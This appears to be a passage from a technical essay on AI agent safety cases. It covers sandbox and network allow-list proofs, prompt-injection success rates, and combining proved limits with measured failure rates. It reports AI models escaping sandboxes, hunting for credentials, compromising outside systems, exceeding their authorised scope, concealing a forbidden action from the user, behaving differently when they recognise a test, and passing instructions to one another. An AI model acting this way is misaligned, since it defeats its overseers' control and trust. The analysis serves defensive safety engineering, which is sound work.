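This can be written as a small formula. For an address d, let F(d) be the set of all operations available at d, through any account that the agent might have a key to. A list D of allowed addresses then grants

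⋃ over d in D of F(d)

The check establishes that the agent contacts only addresses in D, whatever the model outputs. But the company wants to know that no outsider receives its data, which follows only if no operation in the union can deliver data to an outsider. One address on Cowork's list offered file uploads to any Anthropic customer, so an outsider could receive data even though the agent contacted only listed addresses.

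The union grows with each added address, and some single entries add a great deal to it. *ai safety vs security*, a blog post about the sandboxes of AI companies, criticises an OpenAI test environment that allowed every address ending in ".blob.core.windows.net", a domain shared by Microsoft's cloud storage customers. The environment also blocked POST, a common type of web request for submitting data, on the premise that this would stop agents from writing to the internet, but other types of request can carry data too. The post notes that OpenAI had not explained why it chose this configuration.

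Anthropic's repair narrowed the permission. A proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic, now accepts requests to the company's interface only if they carry the session key issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because, on the server, Cowork's requests look like any other customer's. However, a program that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy. The claim therefore depends on the virtual machine's internal security as well as on the list.

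The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, similarly distinguishes between reaching a resource and having authority to act there. It recommends tying each permission to a specific actor, action, resource and condition. For pay_invoice, "may contact the bank" is too broad if the bank's interface can also add payees or raise limits. The permission should cover only paying a listed supplier, from one account, up to €100. The company should also keep the supplier register out of the assistant's reach, because an assistant that can change a supplier's account number can satisfy the trusted-payee rule and still pay a criminal.

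### Whether anyone reads the requests

A safety case that counts user approval as a safeguard assumes that somebody has judged each request. Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic concludes from its experience that people pay less attention to each request as the requests accumulate. NVIDIA also warns that users fall into the habit of approving without reading.

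The 93% approval rate could reflect either habit or attention, since a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. To tell which, the company needs to know how often people approve requests they should refuse. It could occasionally show the user a payment to an invented supplier, which the gate will block even if the user approves it, and record the answer.

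Anthropic's main response was to ask users for approval less often. A sandbox built into the operating system now lets Claude Code write inside the project folder and denies network access by default, which reduced requests by 84%. Users should have more attention for each remaining request, although Anthropic gives no figures on whether their decisions improved. It also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting suits work that the user can undo, but it may come too late to stop a payment.

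People also need to be able to judge what they are approving. Most users of Claude Cowork cannot read computer commands, so Anthropic gave it a fixed boundary instead of relying on their approval. The user of the office assistant can tell whether the company deals with Acme, but she is unlikely to notice two wrong digits in Acme's account number. The scaffold should check the number against the register and ask her only whether the company deals with Acme. NVIDIA adds that an action that breaks the isolation rules should need approval every time, because a single approval is not an adequate control on later repeats.

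### Does the proof depend on the model after all?

Every failure described so far could have happened with a mediocre model. The main objection to model-independent claims is that their assumptions are less likely to hold when the model is more capable.

A proof covers all outputs within its formal description of the system. In the description of the payment gate, a request is a number and a payee. In the running system, it is a string of characters that several programs process before anything compares the number with 100. If some string makes one of those programs misbehave, the proof does not apply. A more capable model is more likely to find such a string, so the company's confidence in a claim meant to hold for every model would depend on which model it uses.

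There is evidence that models look for such openings. Anthropic has seen Claude escape a sandbox to complete a task. Anthropic also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. CoSAI reports that earlier versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model looked for credentials in information about running processes and tried to get around their sandbox.

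*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a test by the security firm Trail of Bits. Its author expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, but was still struck by how often it succeeded and how it did so. The author concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because it gives the agent too much to attack. Even running the virtual machine with a display adds exploitable software.

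According to SC Media's summary of reports by OpenAI and the testing organisation METR, agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation escaped containment in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation ran with reduced safeguards, so it did not resemble an ordinary business deployment.

To see how far the objection reaches, it helps to separate two assumptions:

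- A: the isolation software has no exploitable flaw.
- A(M): model M will not find an exploitable flaw in the isolation software.

A concerns only the software, so its truth does not depend on which model the company uses. If A is true, then A(M) is true for every M, and a proof that rests on A covers every model. But years without a known break-in, or a month of failed attempts by hired testers, support only the claim that the attackers who tried did not find a flaw. This is evidence for A(M) where M is no better at finding flaws than those attackers. The objection therefore does not refute the theorem, but it is right that most of the reasons people have for believing the theorem's assumptions become weaker whenever a stronger model arrives.

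This distinction also explains an apparent conflict between Anthropic and Trail of Bits. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software held in all its products while the parts it had built itself failed, so it recommends mature components that have survived years of attack. But the project settings, the tricked employee and the allowed address all provided ways around the isolation software, so these cases didn't test its strength. Trail of Bits did test a standard virtual machine directly, and its result shows that a component's good record against human attackers is weak evidence of how it will hold up against a model that specialises in hacking. However, Schneier's short post gives no success rate, and the result concerns ordinary configurations, so it doesn't show that a stripped-down virtual machine would also fail.

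The objection is weaker when the model can do less. A coding agent can write any program and use it to probe the whole operating system, whereas the office assistant can only fill in the fields of four tools. If the gate accepts a short number in a fixed format and discards everything else before other software processes it, the assistant has very little to exploit. So the company can be more confident in the €500 daily limit than a software firm can be that its coding agent will stay inside a virtual machine.

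Some security specialists think the summer's incidents had more to do with poor sandboxes than with powerful models. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could escape from most networks in the same way. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, also blames poor construction.

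One case at Anthropic fits this explanation well. In some security evaluations, the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company running the evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had attacked real organisations. It did not have to defeat any isolation to reach them. One attempt to open a web page from inside the environment would have shown that the assumption of no internet access was false.

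In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the security researchers and those who see the incidents mainly as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. For a safety case, the two explanations are compatible. Poor construction can explain why an escape was easy, but that doesn't mean good construction will hold against the next model.

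### Green's assessment and the replies

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) tries to assess both sides of this argument, and his account of the OpenAI incident gives some support to each. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the only service through which they could reach the network, which took skill. But OpenAI also rebuilt a machine without repairing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Green thinks these events may be only a small part of what happened, since investigators keep finding more agent activity on public websites.

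He also identifies a danger that separate sandboxes do not remove. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes how agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. He then imagines personal agents that share email, Slack and documents instead. Such agents would provide the conditions for a worm, an attack that copies itself from one machine to the next. Green notes that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, but nobody has yet seen such an attack outside the laboratory.

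The daily limit on one assistant still holds when that assistant receives a message from an infected agent. Claims about several assistants with separate totals are more likely to fail, because a worm could make fifty of them spend up to their limits on the same day, €25,000 in total. Measured failure rates also become less reliable, because a test on one assistant at a time would not include messages from the other forty-nine.

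One reply to these doubts is to trust less software. Removing the display from a virtual machine also removes the flaws in the display software, including any that nobody has found. A company can also keep secrets out of the sandbox. Willison describes a service from the software company Deno in which programs in the sandbox hold only a placeholder for each password. A proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real password when a request goes to an approved address. An agent that reads every file in the sandbox still does not learn the password. It can use the password at the approved address, however, so the lesson about allowed destinations still applies.

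Engineers can also prove that parts of the isolation software are correct. *What if you could run untrusted code* presents vWasm, a compiler that turns WebAssembly, a portable program format, into machine code that stays within its own memory. A computer-checked proof shows that the stage that adds the restrictions produces safely sandboxed code for any input. Because this result holds for every input, as a model-independent claim holds for every model output, it supports A directly and does not weaken as models improve. A later stage, which writes out the instructions as text, is unproved, but it translates almost line by line, so people can audit it fairly easily.

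Such proofs have their own assumptions, including that the processor works as its manual describes. They also rule out only some of the failures above. A fully verified sandbox would still have let Claude upload files to the attacker's account, because the policy allowed it. Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that his research group has worked on new hardware as well as software to make escapes harder.

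The remaining reply is to put layers of protection where the agent cannot change them. TechRadar describes a scale for judging such layers, taken from a March 2026 classification of sandboxes. At level 0, nothing is enforced. At level 1, the rule works only if the program inside the sandbox cooperates, and the program can ignore it. At level 2, software that the program cannot bypass enforces the rule, but an operator can change the rule. At level 3, the core of the operating system enforces the rule, and nobody can lift it once it applies. At level 4, the restriction is part of the system's structure. A level 1 restriction cannot support a model-independent claim, because it depends on how the model's own programs behave.

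Claude Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic enforces two of them outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would still work even if the agent took full control inside it. But strong isolation also keeps out a company's monitoring software, to which the virtual machine appears as a single closed process. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs may not help much, because a leak through a permitted route appears as an ordinary, authorised request.

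For the office assistant, the most useful outside layer may be the bank. The company can give the assistant a separate account and ask the bank to limit payments from it to €500 a day. An attacker who controls the model, the scaffold and the computer they run on would still have to defeat the bank's systems to take more.

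## Measuring the part that depends on the model

The bank's limit caps what the office assistant can lose, but neither the bank nor the scaffold can check whether the assistant chose the Anna the user meant. To support a claim about how often it chooses correctly, the company has to run the assistant many times and count its mistakes. A result such as "99% accurate" is of little use alone in a safety case, because it holds only for one model in one scaffold, facing one mixture of requests and attacks.

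### A template for the claim

The template below records these conditions. The right-hand column gives an example for the claim "the assistant picks the right recipient among the permitted ones", using invented test results.

| Field | Entry for the recipient claim |
|---|---|
| Model version | M₀, by exact version number, with its reasoning and sampling settings |
| Prompt and scaffold version | Prompt 14, scaffold 3.2, four tools, recipient gate on |
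| Input distribution | Part 1: 1,000 requests drawn at random from the past three months, replayed with their mailboxes. Part 2: 200 attack scenarios written by testers |
| Attacker and attempts | Part 1: none. Part 2: an outsider who knows the tools and can send up to 100 emails per scenario, revising each after seeing the last result |
| Definition of failure | A message goes to a permitted address that the user did not mean |
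| Judge | Whoever wrote the request records the intended address before the run, and software compares it with the address used |
| Bound and confidence | Part 1: 3 failures, so at most 0.8% of runs, at 95% confidence. Part 2: 2 scenarios breached, so at most 3.2% of scenarios, at 95% confidence |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, prompt or tools; six months; or a clear rise in requests that fit two recipients |

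The bound in part 1 is the failure rate at which 1,000 runs would have a 5% chance of producing three or fewer failures. Attacks need the separate bound in part 2. A question to the user, such as "Which Anna?", doesn't count as a failure. The testers should still count these questions separately, because a model that always asks would have no failures but would be annoying to use.

The length of a run also affects the claim. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts for agents that hold with probability at least p, at confidence 1 − δ, over windows of k steps. For the office assistant, the natural window is one run, which the scaffold ends after 40 model calls.

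### Forbidden attempts and actual harm

If the assistant works for a month and never pays more than €100 at a time, its payment record doesn't show what the model requested. The payment gate would have produced the same record if the model had requested €10,000 in every run. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the model requests a forbidden action. The harm rate is the share of runs in which the harm happens with enforcement on.

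Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's pre-release evaluations, reports attacks on three models with and without safeguards. Professional testers planted instructions in 129 simulated browser environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, and with the models reasoning at length before acting, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. No attempt succeeded against any of the three when Anthropic switched on auto mode. This mode combines detectors that inspect incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The results with auto mode on would not, by themselves, show that attacks without safeguards succeeded about thirty times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5.

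Those zeros are not a proof either, because the detectors and the classifier can miss things. With auto mode on, one attack in 1,290 still succeeded against an older model, Opus 4.8. By the "rule of three", if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, or 2.3% for 129 scenarios.

A safety case argues that serious harm is unlikely, so it needs the harm rate of the complete system. For the payment limits, the proof shows that this rate is zero as long as its assumptions hold. A month without an excessive payment is some evidence for those assumptions, such as that every payment goes through the gate, but very little evidence about the model. No gate checks the choice between two Annas, so every wrong choice sends a message to the wrong Anna, and the company measures the harm rate directly.

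The attempt rate is still useful as supporting evidence. Engineers can use it to estimate how much harm to expect if an assumption behind the proof is false, and a sudden rise may be the first sign of an attack. They can measure it by having the gate record every request it blocks and counting the runs with at least one blocked request. They should also run the assistant with a simulated bank and the gate off, because blocking a request can change what the assistant tries next.

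If a check catches only some attempts, the harm rate depends on both the model and the check. Let a be the share of runs with one harmful attempt, and c the share of those attempts that the check catches. Then

harm rate = a × (1 − c)

Anthropic reports that auto mode in Claude Code blocks about 83% of overeager actions, which are actions that go beyond what the user asked for. If 2% of runs contain such an action, it gets through in about 0.34% of runs, compared with about 3.4% if 20% of runs contain one. Safety therefore depends on how often the model attempts these actions as well as on the catch rate. The catch rate may also change with the model, because a new model's mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. The browser results for Opus 5 do not update the 83% figure, since they concern planted instructions.

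More recent figures come from a test OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Because those safeguards were absent, the 0% is more informative about the model than a 0% measured behind a gate. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

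### How the number of attempts changes the figure

An attacker who can send the assistant one email can usually send a hundred. If every attempt succeeded with the same probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. For p = 0.1% and k = 100, the formula gives 9.5%. The table compares the formula with these and other results, including older ones for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last three rows come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 5.

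| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

All the measured figures are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 92 of 100 scenarios are impossible to breach and that each attempt on the other eight succeeds 1.25% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.1%, the same as for Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has breached 5.7% of the scenarios on average, because most of the attempts were on the 92 that are impossible to breach.

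Adaptation has the opposite effect. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, which can push the result above the formula's prediction. Rounding also matters. If "about 0.1%" were really 0.055%, independent attempts would give 5.3%. So neither of Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 can be computed from the other, and a company that wants to make a claim about 100 attempts has to test 100 attempts.

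The way testers count can change the result even more. Anthropic gave Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With Opus 5 reasoning at length, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Detectors on the incoming data reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios.

In another test, Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, and 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded. All the successes, about 15, came from one of the 14 scenarios, where roughly 7.5% of attempts succeeded. The average would be far too low an estimate for a company whose use resembled that scenario.

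An attacker who wants the salary list needs only one success, so the safety case should give the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The company can partly control the number of attempts. If the scaffold passes the assistant at most 20 emails a day from unknown senders, an attacker relying on such emails gets at most 20 attempts a day, whatever the model does. This limit may make some genuine new customers wait.

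### Why a published figure cannot fill in the template

Developers' figures can help a company choose a model, but the results depend heavily on the test. Anthropic stopped using the benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 figures because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. The replacement has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan and its partners collected in a competition and selected because they worked on several models. The 0.2% for Opus 5 and the 0.1% for Opus 4.7 therefore come from different tests and don't show that Opus 5 resists single attacks less well. The new benchmark's attacks are also fixed in advance, so its results for 15 attempts don't measure how well a model resists 15 attempts by someone who adapts to it.

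Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in an agent's data had average success rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna in OpenAI's tests. Anthropic reports that attackers on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in production.

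The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A newer model can also improve on one claim and get worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But in tests without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. The refusal rate matters when an attacker tricks an employee into giving the agent a malicious request.

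The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 followed in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. The office assistant calls four tools and doesn't use a graphical interface, so that weakness may not affect it, but the company has to run its own test to find out.

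### What can make the measured rate wrong

A bound on attacks is less reliable when the attackers in the test are weak. Nasr and colleagues argued in 2025 that defences which withstand a fixed set of known attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them. Anthropic's adaptive tests differ in how the attacker adapted. In the coding test, Shade had trained on the same scenarios with earlier models, and Anthropic then transferred Shade's attacks to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases.

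Testers can also overestimate the risk. As Anthropic points out, real attackers usually do not know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The company should give skilled testers its prompt, its scaffold and a stated budget, and let them attack the complete defence. It can then pay outsiders for any successful attack on the live system, as Anthropic has done for earlier models. If an outsider succeeds in a way the testers missed, the testers' budget or methods were inadequate.

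When the steps of a run depend on each other, a sample can look larger than it is. If the assistant confuses the two Annas early in a run, it will probably keep using the wrong address. A thousand runs of 20 steps are therefore not 20,000 independent tests. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating bounds from such dependent records as an open problem. Counting each run once, as a success or a failure, avoids much of the difficulty, provided the runs are independent of each other.

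Repeated attempts on one scenario need the same care. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the 2,800 attempts covered only 14 scenarios. If those 14 were a random sample from a larger set, a breach in one of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a breach rate as high as about 30% across the set. Adding scenarios would reduce this uncertainty much more than repeating attempts on the same 14.

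Sometimes only a rate per step is available. If e is the average failure rate per step and a run has at most n steps, then at most a fraction n × e of runs contain a failure, whether or not the steps are independent. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Opus 5 found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single replies from the model). At the same rate, an agent limited to 40 replies per run would make such an attempt in fewer than 0.4% of runs. Any attempts that the monitoring missed would raise this figure.

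A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Opus 5 was less likely than several earlier models to say it suspected a test, but Anthropic does not know why. When Anthropic analysed the model's internal activity, it found cases where the model was aware of a grader but did not mention it. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it mistook the test for real use.

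A model can also mistake real use for training. During internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command that its instructions prohibited, and did not tell the user. Readouts of its internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader would view the action, although this was not a training exercise.

The template's replayed requests make it harder for the model to recognise a test. The model receives only text, so it cannot distinguish a replay from a real case if the text is identical. The match lasts only until the model does something it did not do in the original run. From then on, the testers have to simulate the mailbox and the replies, and an unrealistic simulation may reveal that it is a test. They can compare the failure rate in replays with the rate among real runs chosen at random for review. A higher rate in real use would suggest that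 the replays are too easy or that the model recognises them.

Even a sound measurement goes out of date as use changes. Suppose the assistant picks the wrong person in 0.1% of requests that fit only one permitted recipient, and in 5% of ambiguous requests, which fit two. If 2% of requests are ambiguous, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If new staff share names with existing staff and the ambiguous share rises to 10%, the failure rate rises to about 0.6%, even though the model is the same.

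Bensalem and colleagues treat a system's guarantees as invalid outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers have certified it. They also list the gradual weakening of guarantees under drift as an unsolved problem. For the office assistant, the company can measure the failure rate separately for clear and ambiguous requests, track the share of each, and recalculate the overall rate every month. This corrects for a change in the mix but not for new kinds of request, so someone also has to review a random sample of recent runs.

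Scoring errors can distort the result even if the tests are realistic. Software can easily check a recipient by comparing two addresses, and Anthropic's browser test also used a program to check whether each attack had worked. But automatic scoring can go wrong, as AgentDojo's did, and no simple program can decide whether a summary is faithful to three emails.

Suppose a second model judges the summaries. Let p be the true share of bad summaries, s the share of bad summaries that the judge flags, and f the share of good ones that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall is

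q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 1% of summaries are bad, and the judge flags 80% of the bad ones (s) and 1% of the good ones (f). It then flags about 1.8% of all summaries (q), and more than half of those are good. Testers who know s and f can calculate the true rate of bad summaries as p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f). To estimate f, people can check a random sample of summaries and see what share of the good ones the judge flagged. Bad summaries are too rare for such a sample to give a reliable s, so testers can write several hundred with known mistakes, mix them in with the rest, and see what share the judge flags. These planted mistakes should resemble the ones the assistant makes, because a judge that flags every wrong date may still miss an omitted deadline.

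## Combining a proof with a measured failure rate

The company can now prove that, if certain assumptions are true, no payment exceeds €100, and it has measured how often the assistant picks the wrong Anna. The directors who must approve the assistant want to know how likely it is to do serious harm and how bad that harm could be. To answer this, the engineers combine their claims differently depending on whether the claims concern different hazards, two defences against one hazard, the size and frequency of one loss, or successive stages of one task. All the input figures below for the assistant are illustrative.

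### Different hazards: add the failure rates

Suppose the assistant messages the wrong person in 1% of runs, sends a misleading summary in 0.5% and misses a deadline in 0.1%. If F₁, …, Fₘ are the possible failures, then

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(F₁) + … + P(Fₘ)

The sum counts a run with two failures twice, so it can be too high but never too low. Here the sum is 1.6%, so at least 98.4% of runs are free of all three failures. The bound holds however the failures are related, and requires only that the rates refer to the same unit and the same mixture of requests. The engineers cannot, for example, add a rate per message to a rate per run.

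A common alternative is to multiply the success rates, which gives 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999 = 0.98406. This is correct only if the failures are independent. It improves on 0.984 by only 6 runs in 100,000 because the failures are rare.

The chances of error in the bounds also add up. If testers bound each of the three rates at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in the total, they need about 98.3% confidence in each bound.

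For proved claims, the sum includes the chance that their assumptions are false. The payment limits, the list of permitted recipients and the ban on messaging outsiders all assume that every action passes the gate. If the engineers think there is a 1% chance that this assumption is false, they should add 1% once for all three claims.

### One hazard with two defences: multiply

A payment above €100 normally requires two things to go wrong. The model has to request it, and the gate has to let it through. Let N be the event that at least one of the proof's assumptions is false, and let q be the probability of N. Then

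P(harm) = P(harm | N) × q + P(harm | not N) × (1 − q)

The proof makes the second term zero, because this harm cannot happen when all the assumptions are true. If the harm also requires a harmful request from the model, then P(harm | N) is at most r, the chance that the model makes such a request in a run when N is true. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ q × r

Suppose the engineers put q at 0.02. If r is 0.001, the bound is 0.00002, or one run in 50,000. If r is 0.06, the bound is 0.0012, or about one run in 830. These two values of r are close to Anthropic's results for one attack and for 100 adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.7. With no evidence about the model, the engineers have to assume r is 1, and the bound is 0.02.

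If another program has a copy of the bank password, the assumption about the gate is false in every run until somebody notices, so "one run in 50,000" is not an independent risk in each run. The figures describe a 98% chance that the gate never lets an excessive payment through, and a 2% chance of a system in which up to one run in 1,000 makes one. The chance of at least one excessive payment is therefore at most 2% for any number of runs, provided q covers the whole period. Treating the runs as independent would give 18% over 10,000 runs.

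*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives two reasons for estimating the probability that a system is imperfect. The estimate helps engineers assess the chance that the system will never fail in its lifetime, and it helps them assess systems with two defences. The estimate has to change with the evidence. A single excessive payment through the gate would show that N is true, raising q to 1 and the bound to r until engineers repair the flaw.

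### The result behind the product

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) proves a result of this form for safety systems with two channels. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. Assessors instead required it to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might credibly claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

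Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly selected demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. They make the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A fails, and derive

P(system fails on a randomly selected demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Engineers cannot usually multiply two channels' failure rates to find how often both fail together. If two complex channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, engineers cannot conclude that both fail together on only one in a million, because some demands are difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by multiplying channel A's failure rate by the probability that channel B is imperfect. Imperfection is a property of B as a whole, so learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not make A more likely to fail on a randomly chosen demand.

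They extend the result to monitored architectures, in which a simple monitor watches a complex channel and raises an alarm when the channel violates a safety property. The office assistant is closer to this arrangement, with the model as the complex channel and the gate as the monitor. The product applies only if the gate is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a follow-up study by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise limits the simple product to such special cases. A second language model that judges payments would not qualify, because nobody can credibly claim that it will never make a mistake.

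Even with a proof, the gate may be imperfect in this sense, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat a proof as evidence for a low p_B and consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. These values are expert judgements, and in 2012 nobody had experience of assessing them. The 2% used for the assistant is a little more cautious than this range, but it also has to cover human approvals, remote tools and an operating system, all more complex than a hard-wired shutdown system.

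### How an attacker can break the conditions

The inequality P(harm) ≤ q × r does not require independence, because r is defined for runs in which an assumption is false. But engineers usually measure the model's failure rate without knowing of any flaw, and they can use that rate for r only if the flaw does not make harmful requests more likely. Littlewood and Rushby's argument justifies using it when demands are selected randomly, but an attacker chooses them deliberately.

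Suppose the gate misreads "1.000" as one euro, while the bank reads it as a thousand. In ordinary use, the model might write an amount like this once in 1,000 runs. An attacker who discovers the flaw will write every email to make the model use that format, and r could rise from 0.001 to almost 1. A capable model trying to get round a refusal could raise r in a similar way without an attacker.

The company can get a more relevant value of r by planting a flaw like this in a test copy of the gate, telling skilled testers about it and letting them attack. This result also depends on which flaw the company plants and on the testers' budget. If the company can't test attacks that target a flaw, it should use r = 1 for attacks and claim only that the probability of harm is at most q.

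A low r gives no protection against failures that bypass the model entirely, such as the hooks in Claude Code's settings files. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that defeat both channels at once. In the assistant's notation, where C is the probability of harm from such a cause, the bound becomes

P(harm) ≤ C + q × r

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, the failure rate of channel A is 10⁻³ and the probability that B is imperfect is 10⁻². The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half from C and half from the product of the other two figures. Reducing those two figures to 10⁻⁴ each would shrink their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. Their value of C follows a British practice of rejecting smaller claims about common causes.

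A value as low as 10⁻⁵ would be hard to defend for the assistant, because the same scaffold runs the gate and handles the model's input. If the engineers estimate C at 0.001, it is 50 times the 0.00002 they calculated for q × r, so they would gain much more by looking for ways around the gate than by making the model refuse more attacks.

The engineers' beliefs about q and r can also be linked. If the model fails a test because the developers misunderstood a requirement, the gate may rest on the same misunderstanding, so the engineers should raise their estimate of q too. Littlewood and Rushby use C to account for this effect. They also report a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't assume the beliefs are independent, and summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, if the engineers are 95% confident that q is below 0.02 and 90% confident that r is below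 0.06, they can be at least 85% confident that q × r is below 0.0012.

A gate can also create a hazard by blocking an action that should go ahead. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, whose monitoring software treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as impossible. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The software classified the readings as a data link fault and reset the link, which blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had met its specification, which was wrong. For the assistant, wrongly blocking an urgent payment is a separate hazard, so the engineers should add its rate to the others.

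### A proved ceiling and a measured frequency

A proof can also limit the size of a loss while a measurement gives its frequency. Suppose the assistant makes n payments a day of c euros each, and each has probability p of being wrong. If the company loses the whole amount of every wrong payment, the day's loss L satisfies

expected value of L = n × c × p, and always L ≤ K

where K is the proved daily limit. With five payments of €100 and an error rate of 0.2%, the average loss is 5 × €100 × 0.002 = €1 a day, and the loss is never more than €500.

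The average loss is €1 a day whether or not the errors are independent, but the pattern of losses differs. If the errors are independent, the company loses money on about 1% of days, nearly always €100. If all five payments go wrong together, perhaps because of one forged supplier record, it loses €500 on 0.2% of days. The ceiling holds in both cases, so the company can rely on it without knowing which pattern to expect.

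The average does not apply during a successful attack, when the loss could be €500 every day until someone notices. The ceiling holds only if the proof's assumptions are true, and they may not be. Suppose the account holds €200,000, q is 0.02, and the model would try to empty the account on one day in 1,000 if the limit were not working. This adds an expected loss of up to 0.02 × 0.001 × €200,000 = €4 a day, four times the loss from ordinary errors. Keeping only €500 in the assistant's account would reduce this added loss to one cent a day.

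### Chains of contracts

Tasks often have stages that depend on one another. In an assume-guarantee contract, a part of the system guarantees a result if its assumption is true. Engineers can chain these contracts if each part's guarantee implies the next part's assumption.

In a May 2026 position paper, Bensalem and colleagues propose three such layers. The user layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the organisation's policies before anything runs. The operational layer checks that engineers have certified the system for the current situation. The functional layer monitors the actions as they happen. For the office assistant, these layers could check that the user asked for the payment, that the supplier register is up to date, and that each tool call stays within its limits.

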